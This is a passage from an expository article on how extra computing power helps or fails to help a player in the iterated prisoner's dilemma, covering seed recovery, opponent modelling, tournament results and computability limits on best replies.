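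The proof guarantees a profit in only one round, however, so the total gain over 1,000 rounds could be less than one point. An opponent with unlimited computing power could win hundreds of points. Hubáček and colleagues leave open whether a polynomial-time player could also win a fixed amount per round if one-way functions did not exist.

### Recovering the forgiver's seed

A well-designed generator doesn't help much if its seed is so short that the stronger player can try every possibility. Suppose the weaker player uses a known generator with a 40-bit seed and forgives with probability 1/4, as before. The stronger player can't see the tosses while it cooperates, because the weaker player then cooperates whatever the result. The stronger player has to defect to find out whether the next toss was "forgive".

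Each toss has 0.81 bits of entropy, so the stronger player needs about 50 tosses to identify a 40-bit seed. It can get them by alternating between defection and cooperation for 100 rounds. Compared with steady cooperation, it loses an average of 0.25 points per test defection, or 12.5 points in total. Defecting continuously would reveal the same number in 50 rounds, but the player would lose a full point per round, or 50 points.

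The stronger player then runs the generator with each of the 2⁴⁰ (about a trillion) possible seeds and keeps those that match the results. This takes about 18 minutes at a billion seeds a second, and the player can cooperate in the meantime and earn 3 points a round. Fifty tests typically leave about one wrong seed along with the right one. Another 20 tests lose the player 5 points and reduce the expected number of wrong seeds to below 0.01.

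Once it knows the seed, the stronger player defects only when the next toss is "forgive" and averages 3.5 points per round instead of 3. It recovers the 12.5 points in 25 rounds. Over 1,000 rounds it averages about 3.44, if the search takes no game time. The weaker player averages 2.25 both during the tests and afterwards, so it can't tell from its score when the stronger player has found the seed.

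The weaker player can prevent this with a longer seed:

| Source of the tosses | Test defections needed | Cost of the tests | Rounds to recover the cost | Seeds to search |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 40-bit seed | About 50 | 12.5 points | 25 | 10¹² |
| 256-bit seed | About 316 | 79 points | 158 | 10⁷⁷ |
| True coin tosses | No number is enough | 0.25 points each | Never | None |

A 256-bit seed requires only about six times as many tests as a 40-bit seed, and a patient player could easily run them. The results would give the stronger player enough evidence to identify the seed, but at a billion seeds a second, the search would take more than 10⁶⁰ years. With true coin tosses, there is no seed to find and past results don't help predict the next one, so each test loses a quarter of a point with no benefit.

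The defence also takes much less work than the attack, because each extra bit in the seed requires one coin toss from the weaker player at the start of the game but doubles the stronger player's search. If the weaker player can handle only 40 bits at a time, it can draw a new seed every 100 rounds, which is about when the tests would end. It would then use 0.4 random bits per round, half of what true coin tosses would take. The stronger player can therefore count on finding the seed only if the weaker player has very little true randomness, uses a poor generator or doesn't realise that anyone is looking for the seed.

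### Faster than trying every seed

A long seed protects the weaker player only if the stronger player has no method much faster than trying every possibility. The Exponential Time Hypothesis, which Russell Impagliazzo and Mohan Paturi introduced in 1999, gives a general reason to think that some searches of this kind are slow. It concerns 3-SAT, the problem of deciding whether a set of true-or-false variables can satisfy a list of conditions, each involving three variables. Under the hypothesis, every method for solving 3-SAT with *n* variables takes at least 2ᶜⁿ steps, for some fixed *c* greater than 0.

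AI models at OpenAI and Anthropic refuted the hypothesis in October 2026. Computational Complexity's *The Exponential Time Refutation* (2026), a blog post by Lance Fortnow, gives the running time of OpenAI's algorithm. Apart from a polynomial factor, it is 2 raised to a power of at most a constant times

*n* · log log *n* / √(log *n*).

As *n* grows, this power becomes a smaller and smaller fraction of *n*, which the hypothesis had ruled out.

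The stronger player can write its search for a seed as a 3-SAT problem. The formula has one variable for each bit of the seed and others for the intermediate steps of the generator's calculation. Its conditions require every step to be correct and the results to match the tosses the stronger player has seen. Any solution contains a seed that produces those tosses.

The algorithm in Anthropic's *A 2^o(n) Time Algorithm for 3-SAT* (2026) also counts the solutions, as OpenAI's does. Even before identifying the seed, the stronger player could use this to count the seeds that fit the evidence, and then how many of those make the next toss "forgive". The second count divided by the first is the chance of forgiveness, and an isolated defection raises the player's expected score whenever this chance is above 1/3.

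The new algorithms save time only if the formula needs few enough variables. If the number of steps in the generator's calculation grows only in proportion to the length of the seed, the search eventually becomes much faster than trying every seed. If the number of steps grows with the square of the length, so does the number of variables, and the algorithm is slower than trying every seed. Computational Complexity notes that translating the travelling salesman problem into 3-SAT also adds so many variables that the new algorithm gives no improvement. A method that worked for all such problems would have to solve 3-SAT far faster than the new algorithms do.

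The refutation also leaves open whether one-way functions exist. The new running time still grows faster than any polynomial, and a pseudorandom generator only has to withstand polynomial-time opponents. Finding a particular generator's seed may still take exponential time, but the Exponential Time Hypothesis can no longer be used to show this.

The algorithm behind the refutation is no faster than an ordinary search at finding a seed of realistic length, such as 40 or 256 bits. Even if the constant in the running time were 1, the exponent would fall to half of *n* only when the formula had 2²⁵⁶ variables. Szeider, in *OpenAI's claimed refutation of ETH*, calculated from the details of OpenAI's algorithm that it tries every possibility unless the input has at least 2¹³¹⁰⁷¹ variables and clauses, which is more than any computer could store.

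## Working out how the opponent reacts and choosing the best reply

To benefit from prediction in the iterated prisoner's dilemma, the player with more computing power needs to know how its opponent reacts to its moves. It can make test moves, fit a model to the opponent's responses, and work out the best reply to that model. While playing this reply, it keeps checking that the opponent still behaves as the model predicts.

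### The best reply to a known automaton

Suppose first that the model is exact and the opponent is a finite automaton. In each state, the stronger player can cooperate or defect, and each choice has a known payoff and next state. Freund and colleagues note that the stronger player can always do best by repeating one loop that visits no state twice. Any long sequence of play breaks down into such loops, apart from a few leftover rounds, so its long-run average payoff can't be higher than the best loop's.

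Dynamic programming finds the best loop quickly. The player calculates the highest total it can reach in each state after one round, uses those totals to find the highest totals after two rounds, and so on. For an automaton with 1,000 states, this takes about two million additions. Calculating the reply therefore takes far less computation than searching through all the automata the opponent might be using.

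Tit for two tats is a good example of an exploitable automaton. It defects only after two defections in a row, so a single accident doesn't set off retaliation. It needs three states, to distinguish between no recent defection, one defection, and two or more in a row. An opponent can take it round four different loops:

| Stronger player's repeated moves | Stronger player's average | Weaker player's average |
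|---|---|---|
| Cooperate | 3 | 3 |
| Defect, cooperate | 4 | 1.5 |
| Defect, defect, cooperate | 3.33 | 1.67 |
| Defect | 1 | 1 |

The best reply to tit for two tats is to alternate between defecting and cooperating, which earns 4 points a round and leaves the weaker player 1.5. If the weaker player switched to constant defection, it would get only 1. This weakness showed up as early as Axelrod's second tournament. According to *Is it Accidental or Intentional?* (Au and Nau, 2006), John Maynard Smith entered tit for two tats there, and it lost to Tester, a program that may defect in every other round.

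Tit for tat is easy to predict, but no repeating sequence of moves against it earns a patient player more than steady cooperation, and they can find that strategy without modelling the opponent.

Similar reasoning applies to every automaton with one cooperative and one hostile state. If the automaton stays in its cooperative state when the opponent defects, the opponent can defect forever and get 5 a round. If it switches to its hostile state instead, every payoff of 5 is followed by a payoff of at most 1, so the opponent can't average more than 3. An automaton therefore needs at least three states to be partly exploitable, as tit for two tats is.

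### Opponents that choose at random

An opponent that remembers only the last round is also easy to reply to, even if it randomizes its moves. The stronger player faces a decision problem with four states, one for each outcome of the last round, and has to choose a move for each. There are only 16 ways to do this, so it can calculate the average payoff of each and pick the best.

An unreliable version of tit for tat copies its opponent's last move with probability *r* and otherwise does the opposite. Against it, always cooperating earns an average of 3*r* per round, alternating earns 2 + *r*/2, and always defecting earns 5 − 4*r*. Cooperation is therefore best when *r* is above 0.8, alternation when it is between 2/3 and 0.8, and defection when it is below 2/3.

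Gaudesi, Piccolo and colleagues (2016), in *Exploiting Evolutionary Modeling to Prevail in Iterated Prisoner's Dilemma Tournaments*, used these opponents to test Tages, a program that builds a model of its opponent during the game. The last column gives Tages's average over ten games of 200 rounds.

| Reliability of tit for tat | Always cooperate | Alternate | Always defect | Tages |
|---|---|---|---|---|
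| 100% | 3.00 | 2.50 | 1.00 | 2.96 |
| 90% | 2.70 | 2.45 | 1.40 | 2.46 |
| 80% | 2.40 | 2.40 | 1.80 | 2.21 |
| 70% | 2.10 | 2.35 | 2.20 | 2.30 |
| 60% | 1.80 | 2.30 | 2.60 | 2.46 |
| 50% | 1.50 | 2.25 | 3.00 | 2.63 |

Against strict tit for tat, Tages came close to the best possible score. Randomness in the opponent's moves lowered Tages's score by up to 0.37 points a round, because it made the opponent hard to model. In 98% of rounds against strict tit for tat, Tages had a model that fitted the whole game so far and correctly predicted the next move. This fell to 25% when the opponent copied Tages's last move only 80% of the time. Even a perfect model wouldn't have allowed exploitation in any of these cases. The best reply earns more than 3 points a round only if the opponent copies less than half the time, because it is then more likely to cooperate after a defection than after cooperation.

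A player can also solve the four-state problem by looking a fixed number of rounds ahead. *A Predictive Strategy for the Iterated Prisoner's Dilemma* (Prentner, 2020) describes a program called PREDICTOR that considers the current round and the next. After mutual cooperation with tit for tat, cooperating now and defecting in the next round would earn 3 + 5 = 8 points, while defecting in both would earn 5 + 1 = 6, so PREDICTOR cooperates. It repeats the calculation in the next round and cooperates again, so it never carries out the planned defection.

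Looking two rounds ahead isn't always enough. Suppose the opponent plays tit for tat but forgives 40% of defections, truly at random. PREDICTOR calculates that it would score 8 points over two rounds by cooperating now and 7.6 by defecting now, so it cooperates and averages 3 points per round. If it alternated between cooperating and defecting, it could average 3.1 and the opponent would average 2.1. The short look-ahead overvalues keeping the opponent cooperative because it assumes that the player can defect in the next round and score 5.

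Au and Nau's program, the Derived Belief Strategy (DBS), looks 60 rounds ahead. Searching every possible future would involve more than a billion cases after only 15 rounds. DBS avoids this by working backwards from the last imagined round and storing one value for each of the four outcomes.

These calculations are easy because the player can always see the current state, which is the result of the last round. If the opponent is an automaton that moves between hidden states at random, a player who knows the whole machine may still not know its current state. The player then has to plan for every series of responses it might see and for what each would suggest about the hidden state. Freund and colleagues proved that even estimating the best achievable payoff against such a machine, to within an error that shrinks with the square root of its size, is PSPACE-complete. This means the problem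 is as hard as any that a computer can solve with a polynomial amount of memory, however long it takes. Most computer scientists believe that no polynomial-time method exists for such problems.

This difficulty doesn't arise if the automaton chooses its moves at random but changes state in a fixed way. The player can then keep track of the state, and the best reply is again a repeated loop.

### Learning the reaction rule from play

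In practice, the stronger player starts without a model of its opponent. Suppose it has been cooperating with an opponent that might be using tit for tat, tit for two tats or unconditional cooperation. It can test which by defecting once and then cooperating. If the opponent retaliates, it is using tit for tat, and the stronger player has earned 5 + 0 points over those two rounds instead of 3 + 3, one point less than if it had kept cooperating.

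If the opponent doesn't retaliate, the stronger player can defect twice in a row and then cooperate. Against tit for two tats, this earns 10 points in three rounds instead of the 12 it could expect from alternating between defection and cooperation, so the test loses two points. If the opponent cooperates unconditionally, the stronger player can earn 5 points a round from then on by always defecting, instead of 4. The tests lose few points because, unlike grim, none of these three opponents responds to a defection by defecting forever.

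Probabilities take longer to learn. Against the random forgiver, defecting scores better than cooperating only if the forgiveness rate is above 1/3. The stronger player needs about a hundred test defections to tell a rate of 1/4 from one of 1/3 with reasonable confidence. If the rate is 1/4, these tests lower its score by about 25 points in total.

The choice of test moves also matters. In *The Art of War*, Lee, Harper and Fryer (2014) designed a player that ignores its score for the first ten rounds and chooses the moves that should reveal most about the opponent's four probabilities. It then calculates its reply and keeps refining its estimates of those probabilities. They studied it in populations of competing players, where it aims to outscore the other type, so their results don't show how much it would earn in a single long match. David Carmel and Shaul Markovitch's 1998 model-based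 learner was more cautious, and as Au and Nau describe it, it looked ahead to weigh what it could learn from a test against what it might lose, and avoided risky tests.

Freund and colleagues were among the first to ask how efficiently a player could learn an opponent's reaction rule and profit from it. One of their algorithms plays a game called contract, in which the player scores only if both sides choose 1. It faces opponents that choose 1 only after a recent sacrifice.

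Suppose the opponent checks whether there was a sacrifice three or five rounds ago, and the game begins just after a sacrifice. The player knows what kind of opponent it faces but not these two numbers. It chooses 1 until the opponent first chooses 1, which happens in round 3. The player then switches to 0 until the opponent chooses 1 again in round 5, at which point the player knows both numbers.

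The player keeps choosing 0 until the opponent is choosing 1 in every round, so that the recent past is full of sacrifices. It then alternates between two rounds of sacrifice and two rounds of scoring. Because three and five differ by two, there is always a sacrifice either three or five rounds back, so the opponent keeps choosing 1. The player scores in half the rounds.

For other opponents of this kind, the opportunities may come less often. If *g* is the greatest common divisor of all the distances at which the opponent looks for sacrifices, no player can score more than once every *g* rounds on average. The algorithm scores at least half that often, so it always gets at least half of the best possible payoff. The number of rounds it needs for learning grows at most with the cube of the longest distance. The guarantee is for contract and doesn't carry over directly to the prisoner's dilemma,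 but it shows that a player can learn to make profitable sacrifices without knowing the opponent's exact rule.

Their result for automata applies to any game, including the prisoner's dilemma. The automaton may choose its moves at random, with a different probability in each state, but it must change state deterministically. It must also have a low cover time, which is the number of random moves needed for a better than even chance of visiting every state, wherever the automaton starts. Tit for tat and tit for two tats meet this condition. Grim does not, because it never leaves its hostile state.

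The main problem is that the player doesn't know which state the opponent's automaton is in. If the player repeats the same series of moves many times, the states in which the repetitions begin eventually form a cycle. The player can then average the responses from repetitions that began in the same state. It doesn't know the length of the cycle, so it tries every length up to the number of states and rejects those that give inconsistent averages. Once it can recognise the states, it builds a model of the automaton and plays the best loop. Both the number of rounds and the amount of computation are polynomial in the size of the automaton, provided the cover time is too.

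### Modelling opponents in tournaments

These guarantees apply to opponents of a known type. In a tournament, a player may meet many types, and its score depends on who else has entered. A modelling player may succeed because of the computation it does during games or because of what its designers knew about the other entrants.

Prentner tested PREDICTOR on a small scale, in 200-round games against nine strategies that remember only one round and against a copy of itself. It made random test moves in the first 10% of each game. Against tit for tat, it mostly defected at first, then alternated, and finally settled on cooperation. It won the tournament with an average of 2.547 points a round, ahead of generous tit for tat, which sometimes forgives a defection and averaged 2.494.

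PREDICTOR averaged more than 3 a round against only one opponent, the unconditional cooperator, from which it took 4.87. That was the only player in the field that never retaliates, and learning to exploit it takes very little computation. Without that opponent, the published scores would put PREDICTOR fourth with about 2.29 and generous tit for tat first with 2.44. Against a copy of itself, PREDICTOR averaged only 1.19.

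Tages does much more computation. Before each move, it evolves a population of 100 candidate automata as models of the opponent, using mutation and selection for up to 300 generations. It favours models that are small, fit the game so far and would themselves play well. It then simulates every possible continuation over a fixed number of rounds and makes the first move of the best one.

This was enough to find the weakness of tit for two tats. Tages averaged 3.88 against it, while tit for two tats averaged 1.56, close to the theoretical values of 4 and 1.5. With tit for tat, both sides averaged 2.96. Tages also exploited soft majority, which cooperates unless its opponent has defected more often than it has cooperated. Tages averaged 3.59 in that match and soft majority 1.80.

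Gaudesi and colleagues then ran 100,000 random tournaments for each of six sizes, drawing the players from a pool of 37 strategies that included Tages. Tages won 75.5% of the five-player tournaments it entered and 92.4% of the 30-player ones. The next most successful strategy, a version of generous tit for tat that forgives a third of defections, won 40.0% and 10.8% of those it entered.

Much of this gain came from computation during the game, because Tages has no list of likely opponents and builds each model from scratch. However, conditions in these tournaments were favourable to Tages, because the other strategies came from the existing literature, where nobody had designed them to resist a player like it, and because it never met a copy of itself.

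When Gaudesi and colleagues matched Tages with a copy of itself, the two averaged only about 1.4 each. They also matched it with a weakened copy that had a tenth of the population and a tenth of the generations. The weakened copy did better despite using less computing power, averaging 2.06 to the full version's 1.62. The full version's models had grown to dozens of states and fitted past moves too closely to predict future ones. The weakened copy's models had three or four states, and it more often fell back on a simple random rule that favours cooperation if cooperation has scored well.

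Au and Nau designed DBS for a different problem, noise. In the noisy category of a 2005 competition, 165 programs played 200-round games in which 10% of moves were accidentally reversed, and no player could tell which ones. DBS starts by assuming that its opponent uses tit for tat. As it plays, it estimates how likely the opponent is to cooperate after each of the four possible outcomes of a round, giving more weight to recent rounds. If the opponent has responded to an outcome the same way several times in a row, DBS treats that response as a firm rule.

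When the opponent breaks a firm rule in DBS's model, DBS at first treats the move as an accident and leaves the model unchanged. If the opponent keeps breaking the rule, DBS treats this as a change in the opponent's behaviour. The most successful version waited for more than four violations in a row. Waiting loses a few points if the change is real, but it keeps DBS from ending cooperation because of an accident.

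That version came third, with an average of 408.0 points per game, or 2.04 a round. The two programs above it, with 433.8 and 414.1, each had 19 helper programs in the field that recognised them and let them win. Tit for tat came 33rd with 388.2 points, or 1.94 a round.

DBS never defects just to test its opponent, because Au and Nau thought that doing so was risky and that games were too short for DBS to benefit from what it learned. Its advantage over tit for tat came from more cooperation. Against programs outside the three teams with helpers, it achieved mutual cooperation in 54% of rounds, compared with 33% for tit for tat. *Maintaining Cooperation in Noisy Environments* (2006), a shorter paper by Au and Nau, also attributes DBS's success to maintaining cooperation despite noise.

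Another of their entries shows how much the treatment of accidents mattered. It estimated the same kind of probabilities as DBS but had no way to detect accidents, only a rule for forgiving after mutual defection. It came around 30th in three of the five runs and around 70th in the other two. DBS therefore owed its place less to modelling than to the assumption that most opponents follow firm rules, which is a very general kind of knowledge about the field.

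In *Reinforcement Learning Produces Dominant Strategies for the Iterated Prisoner's Dilemma* (2017), Harper, Knight and colleagues tested the value of more detailed knowledge. They trained strategies against a library of more than 170 opponents. In a typical training run, an evolutionary algorithm improved a population of 40 candidates over 500 generations. They then entered the trained strategies in a tournament of 176 strategies, with 200 rounds per game, and repeated the tournament 50,000 times.

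| Strategy | Average without noise | Average with 5% noise |
|---|---|---|
| Trained lookup table | 2.955 | Outside the top 15 |
| Trained 16-state automaton | 2.952 | 2.375 |
| Trained strategy that remembers one round | 2.901 | Outside the top 15 |
| DBS | 2.857 | 2.573 |
| Neural network trained with noise | 2.864 | 2.534 |

Without noise, strategies trained before the tournament took the first eleven places. DBS, which models each opponent during play, came twelfth. The winner does almost no computation during a game. It looks up each move in a table with 64 entries, one for each combination of the opponent's first two moves and both players' last two. Even a trained strategy that consists of just four probabilities beat DBS.

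With 5% noise, DBS came first but took about six times as long to run as one of the trained automata. It did not win with 1% noise. Harper and colleagues point out that the best settings depend on the pool of opponents. The trained strategies weren't perfectly fitted to the final field, because most of their training took place before the library included DBS and several other strategies.

The leading strategies in the tournament without noise never defected first, and their average scores stayed below 3. They gave up the chance to exploit unconditional cooperators in order to keep the cooperation of players that retaliate. Training rewarded this caution because several opponents retaliate harshly.

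All these fields consist of strategies that people chose. Wolfram (2026), in *Games between Programs*, avoided this by pitting every possible small automaton against every other. Wolfram counted 22 distinct two-state machines and 956 with three states. In the prisoner's dilemma, grim had the highest average score against the two-state machines, while tit for tat ranked quite far down. Many of these machines keep cooperating with an opponent that always defects. Once they have defected, grim exploits them by defecting from then on, whereas tit for tat goes back to cooperating.

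Wolfram also measured the gain that larger machines make against the two-state ones. The prisoner's dilemma scores match payoffs of 0, −1, −2 and −3 instead of 5, 3, 1 and 0. The last row of the table was calculated from those payoffs and is for a player that knows in advance which machine it will face.

| Player | Average in matching pennies | Average in the prisoner's dilemma |
|---|---|---|
| Best two-state machine | 0.151 | −0.866 |
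| Best three-state machine | 0.593 | −0.80 |
| Ten-state machine | 1 | −0.73 |
| Player that knows its opponent | 1 | −0.68 |

One extra state closes about half the gap to perfect knowledge in matching pennies and about a third in the prisoner's dilemma. Wolfram found the ten-state machines by mutation and selection against all 22 opponents, so they too benefit from preparation. In matching pennies, the ten-state machine eventually wins every round against every opponent. It uses different states for different opponents, and the opening rounds determine which states it ends up using.

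In the prisoner's dilemma, no machine of any size could average more than −0.73 against this field without knowing its opponent in advance. If it opens with defection, it loses grim's cooperation forever. If it opens with cooperation, it loses the cooperation of another machine, which would cooperate forever with a constant defector but responds to any cooperation by defecting forever. The second loss lowers the average more, so it is best to defect first. The ten-state machine already reaches the −0.73 limit, so more computing power would not raise its average.

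## Opponents whose reactions take too long to learn

A player can use computing power to interpret its evidence, but it can only get that evidence by playing. It never sees how its opponent would have reacted to other moves. Some opponents have a weakness that shows only after a long, specific series of moves. Finding that series takes many rounds, however fast the player can calculate between them.

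### A secret sequence

Fortnow and Whang proved this with a family of automata, each with its own secret sequence of moves. The automaton defects until its opponent has played the whole sequence without interruption. After that, it cooperates for as long as the opponent defects. If the opponent cooperates, the automaton goes back to defecting until the opponent plays the sequence again. An automaton with *n* states can track a sequence of *n* − 1 moves.

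A player that knows the sequence plays it once and then defects forever, averaging 5 points a round to the automaton's 0. Without that knowledge, a player sees only defections until it happens to complete the sequence. All the automata look alike until then, so the player makes the same moves against each. There are 2ⁿ⁻¹ possible sequences, and each round can complete at most one. In any game shorter than 2ⁿ⁻¹ rounds, the player therefore leaves at least one sequence untried, however much it can compute, and it never earns more than 1 point in a round against the automaton with that sequence.

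A player can predict these opponents accurately and still take too long to learn the sequence. A player using the halving algorithm on this family would predict a defection in every round and be right until it completed the sequence, but each correct prediction would rule out at most one automaton. The learning algorithm of Freund and colleagues doesn't help either, because it works only if random moves can explore the automaton quickly. With a 20-move sequence, random moves would take more than a million rounds on average to reach the last state.

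### The cost of searching

The highest payoff in Fortnow and Whang's paper is 4, but the loss from searching is easy to work out with payoffs of 5, 3, 1 and 0. A 20-move sequence has 2²⁰, or 1,048,576, possibilities. Because the sequences can overlap, a well-arranged series of moves contains each of them exactly once and takes only 19 more rounds than there are sequences. Half the moves are cooperation, which earns 0 against a defector, and half are defection, which earns 1. The player therefore averages 0.5 a round during the search, compared with 1 if it always defected.

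If the search takes *L* rounds and the player then earns 5 a round, searching is better than always defecting when

0.5(1 − δᴸ) + 5δᴸ > 1,

which means that δᴸ must be greater than 1/9. For a search of about a million rounds, δ must be within about two millionths of 1. In a game that continues after each round with probability δ, this corresponds to an expected length of at least 477,000 rounds.

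| Moves in the sequence | States | Longest search, in rounds | Time at one round a second | Largest gap between δ and 1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 11 | 1,000 | 17 minutes | 2 × 10⁻³ |
| 20 | 21 | 1 million | 12 days | 2 × 10⁻⁶ |
| 30 | 31 | 1 billion | 34 years | 2 × 10⁻⁹ |
| 40 | 41 | 1 trillion | 35,000 years | 2 × 10⁻¹² |

These figures are for the worst case, in which the right sequence is tried last. If all sequences are equally likely to be right, the search is half as long on average, and for 20 moves δ can be about nine millionths below 1.

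The search is worthwhile only if the player thinks its opponent is likely enough to have a secret sequence. Until the search succeeds, the player can't tell a secret-sequence automaton from an opponent that always defects. If the player thinks there is only a 1% chance that its opponent has a 20-move sequence, δᴸ must be above 0.93 instead of 1/9 for the search to be worthwhile, so δ must be within about 0.07 millionths of 1.

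A player that cares only about its long-run average can ignore how long the search takes. In a game of finite length, searching beats constant defection only if the game lasts at least 1.125 times as long as the search. To average more than 3, and so exploit its opponent, the player needs a game 2.25 times as long as the search.

### Why matching pennies is easier

In matching pennies, computation can take the place of many rounds. A player with enough computing power could use the halving algorithm and lose at most 205 rounds to any 21-state automaton, including one with a secret sequence. The player would have to work through a list of about 10⁶² machines. It wouldn't need to find the sequence, because a player who correctly predicts the automaton's next move wins the round.

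Fortnow and Whang found a method for matching pennies that doesn't need such a list. The player repeats a fixed series of moves and uses the automaton's responses to guess which state it is in. For each response, the player builds a run of moves that win from that state. If a move in the run later loses, two different states must have produced the same response, so the player lengthens the series to distinguish them. An automaton with *n* states has only *n*(*n* − 1)/2 pairs of states, which limits how often the player must do this. Once a run is more than about *n*² moves long, it must contain a repeating loop, and the player repeats that loop forever. If the player doesn't know *n*, it starts with a guess of 2 and doubles it whenever the responses show that it is too low.

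Both the number of rounds and the amount of computation are polynomial in *n*, but the guarantee is loose. Counting the steps in the proof gives a limit that grows roughly as *n*⁹, which is lower than 2ⁿ⁻¹ only for automata with about fifty or more states.

Games other than the prisoner's dilemma can also require a long search. *Learning in Markov Games with Adaptive Adversaries* (Nguyen-Tang and Arora, 2024) studies a learner that chooses a plan for each of many episodes against an opponent that reacts to the plan. It compares the learner's score with what the best single plan would have earned if used from the start, given how the opponent would have reacted to it. Even if the opponent considers only the current plan and always reacts to it in the same way, the learner may need roughly as many episodes as there are possible plans. With two moves to choose from in each of 20 situations,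 there are again 2²⁰ plans.

Nguyen-Tang and Arora avoid this problem by assuming that the opponent reacts similarly to similar plans. The learner's total shortfall then grows only with the square root of the number of episodes, so its average shortfall per episode shrinks towards zero. A secret-sequence automaton violates this assumption as much as possible, since it responds with the same defections to a player who gets 19 of the 20 moves right as to one who gets them all wrong.

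### Tests with permanent consequences

A test can also lower a player's payoff too much because its effects never end. The player could find out with a single defection whether a cooperative opponent uses grim or cooperates unconditionally, but an opponent using grim would then defect in every later round.

After the test, a patient player can expect 5 points a round if its opponent is an unconditional cooperator and at most 1 if its opponent uses grim. It already gets 3 a round, so testing is worthwhile only if the probability of grim is below 1/2. If the other possibility is tit for two tats instead of an unconditional cooperator, the player can get only 4 a round from it, and the probability of grim must be below 1/3. The player has to get these probabilities from something other than the current game, such as its experience with earlier opponents.

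Sometimes any opening move can cause a permanent loss. Loftin and Oliehoek (2022), in *On the Impossibility of Learning to Cooperate with Adaptive Partner Strategies*, describe a player with two actions and two possible partners. One partner gives the player 2 points a round as long as it has only ever chosen the first action, and the other does the same for the second action. After any other choice, either partner switches permanently to a response that gives the player 1. Whichever action the player opens with, it therefore loses a point a round forever against one of the two partners. If it chooses by tossing a coin, it can expect 1.5 points a round against each partner, but no strategy gets 2 against both.

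Theorists usually either exclude opponents like this or ignore the damage they do. Gilboa and Samet's *Bounded Versus Unbounded Rationality* excludes them by allowing the weaker player only connected automata, in which some series of moves leads from any state to any other. Tit for tat and the secret-sequence automata are connected, but grim isn't, because no move gets it out of its hostile state. Against connected automata the stronger player has a dominant strategy, one that does as well in the long run as the best reply to whichever automaton it meets, although the weaker player can sometimes use this fact to threaten the stronger one. The strategy takes an exponential number of rounds, and the secret-sequence automata show that every such strategy must.

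Fortnow and Whang instead allow all finite automata and give the player a grace period, a finite number of rounds to learn about its opponent. They compare the player only with strategies that make the same moves during that period. By this standard, one computer program does as well as possible against every finite automaton. The program first tries to steer the automaton into a group of states that the automaton can never leave and where every state leads to every other. Gilboa and Samet's method works within that group because the group is connected.

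The grace period makes the standard much weaker. Against grim, the only such group is the hostile state, so the program provokes grim and then defects forever, earning 1 point a round when a player who had always cooperated would be earning 3. The program still meets the standard because every strategy in the comparison has also provoked grim.

Mor, Goldman and Rosenschein (1996), in *Learn Your Opponent's Strategy (in Polynomial Time)!*, mention another remedy, letting players leave the game. A player who has provoked grim could then look for a new partner, and would lose only the time it takes to find one.

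Some partners are impossible to learn about reliably even though they forgive every mistake. Loftin and Oliehoek consider partners who are forgiving in the following sense: whatever has happened before, a player who settles on one action and never changes it will eventually earn that action's full long-run payoff. But the partner can keep extending the time this takes.

The proof uses a game in which a player and a partner each choose one of several actions and get a point if their choices match. The partner knows the player's learning algorithm and begins by choosing at random. If the algorithm eventually settles on an action, the partner waits until it probably has, and then reliably matches only an action that the player is unlikely to have settled on. If the algorithm keeps trying different actions, the partner works out how long it usually stays with each one and starts matching an action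 only after the player has stayed with it for longer than that. With ten actions, every learning algorithm has some forgiving partner against whom it averages about 0.32 points a round less than the best fixed action would have earned.

The result requires a partner that knows the algorithm in detail. Some algorithms may either settle down or keep switching, and defeating them may require a strategy that no computer program can carry out. Loftin and Oliehoek leave open whether a program could learn to do well with every forgiving partner that is itself a program.

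### Replies that no program can compute

A stronger player that already knows its opponent's program can calculate a best reply if the opponent is a finite automaton, but it can't do this for every program. In *Computable Strategies for Repeated Prisoner's Dilemma*, Knoblauch (1994) constructed one program that has no best reply and another that has a best reply that no computer program can play.

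A program with no best reply can be quite simple. *A Complete Characterization of Infinitely Repeated Two-Player Games* (Dargaj and Simonsen, 2020) describes one that, in the prisoner's dilemma, defects until its opponent first defects. If that happens in round *t*, the program then defects in every round whose number is a multiple of *t* + 1 and cooperates in all the others. A player who starts defecting in round *t* and never stops averages (5*t* + 1)/(*t* + 1) points per round in the long run. That is 3 if it starts in round 1, 4.6 if it starts in round 9 and 4.96 if it starts in round 99. Waiting one more round always raises the average, but never defecting earns nothing, so there is no best reply. This does the stronger player little harm, since it can get as close to 5 as it likes.

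Fortnow and Whang found a polynomial-time opponent that does much more harm. It uses a numbered list of all programs, each of which has infinitely many test rounds that become rarer as the game goes on. The opponent divides the game into phases, each twice as long as the last. In each phase it checks one program, one of that program's test rounds and one number of steps. It runs the program for that many steps on the history before the test round. If the program finishes after exactly that many steps and chooses the move the player made in the test round, the opponent defects for the whole phase. Otherwise it cooperates throughout.

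A player whose moves come from a program can't avoid these punishments. In each of its test rounds, the program takes some definite number of steps to choose a move, and the opponent eventually checks that number. The resulting phase of defection is longer than all earlier phases together, so by its end the player's average is at most 3, the midpoint between 5 and 1. This happens infinitely often, so the player's long-run average, measured as the lowest level to which it keeps returning, is also at most 3, and no program can exploit this opponent, however fast its computer.

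Yet there is a strategy that averages 5. In each test round, it avoids the move that the program under test would make, and it defects in all other rounds. To follow this strategy, a player would have to know which programs never finish, and no program can determine that in general. The opponent's task is much easier, because it only runs a program for a fixed number of steps.

Dargaj and Simonsen worked out which games allow an opponent program to which a best reply exists, but no computable one. Such programs exist exactly when the player's highest payoff in the game is greater than the limit the opponent can put on it by choosing a particular move. In the prisoner's dilemma these two values are 5 and 1. In matching pennies and rock-paper-scissors they are equal, so a player can simulate the opponent's program and beat each move. The same comparison also shows whether an opponent can reward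 or punish a player who predicts its moves.

Dargaj and Simonsen show that these opponents can be part of an equilibrium. Suppose two patient players cooperate for 3 points each per round. One of them adds a test in rounds 2, 4, 8, 16 and so on. In some of these rounds only one move is correct, and a long calculation determines which. The tester may not finish the calculation until much later. If it then finds that the other player made the wrong move, it defects forever. The tests are too rare to change the average score, so a player who passes them all still averages 3 and has no reason to behave differently. But every computer program eventually fails a test and then averages at most 1.

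Discounting later payoffs reduces the problem but doesn't remove it. John Nachbar and William Zame showed in *Non-computable Strategies and Discounted Repeated Games* (1996) that some programs for the discounted prisoner's dilemma also have no computable best reply. But a computable reply can come close to the best possible score, because rounds in the distant future count for so little. At a discount factor of 0.99, all the rounds after round 460 together are worth less than 0.05 points on the per-round scale. A player who knows the opponent's program could therefore come within 0.05 points of the best possible score by trying every series of 460 moves. That search is finite, but it would take far too long on any real computer.

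### Whether the weaker player should be hard to learn

The secret-sequence automaton is a poor choice for the weaker player. While an opponent searches for the sequence, the weaker player does well, averaging 3, because it gets 5 when the searcher cooperates and 1 when the searcher defects. After a successful search, the weaker player gets 0, which is less than its security level. If the opponent decides that searching isn't worthwhile, both players get 1.

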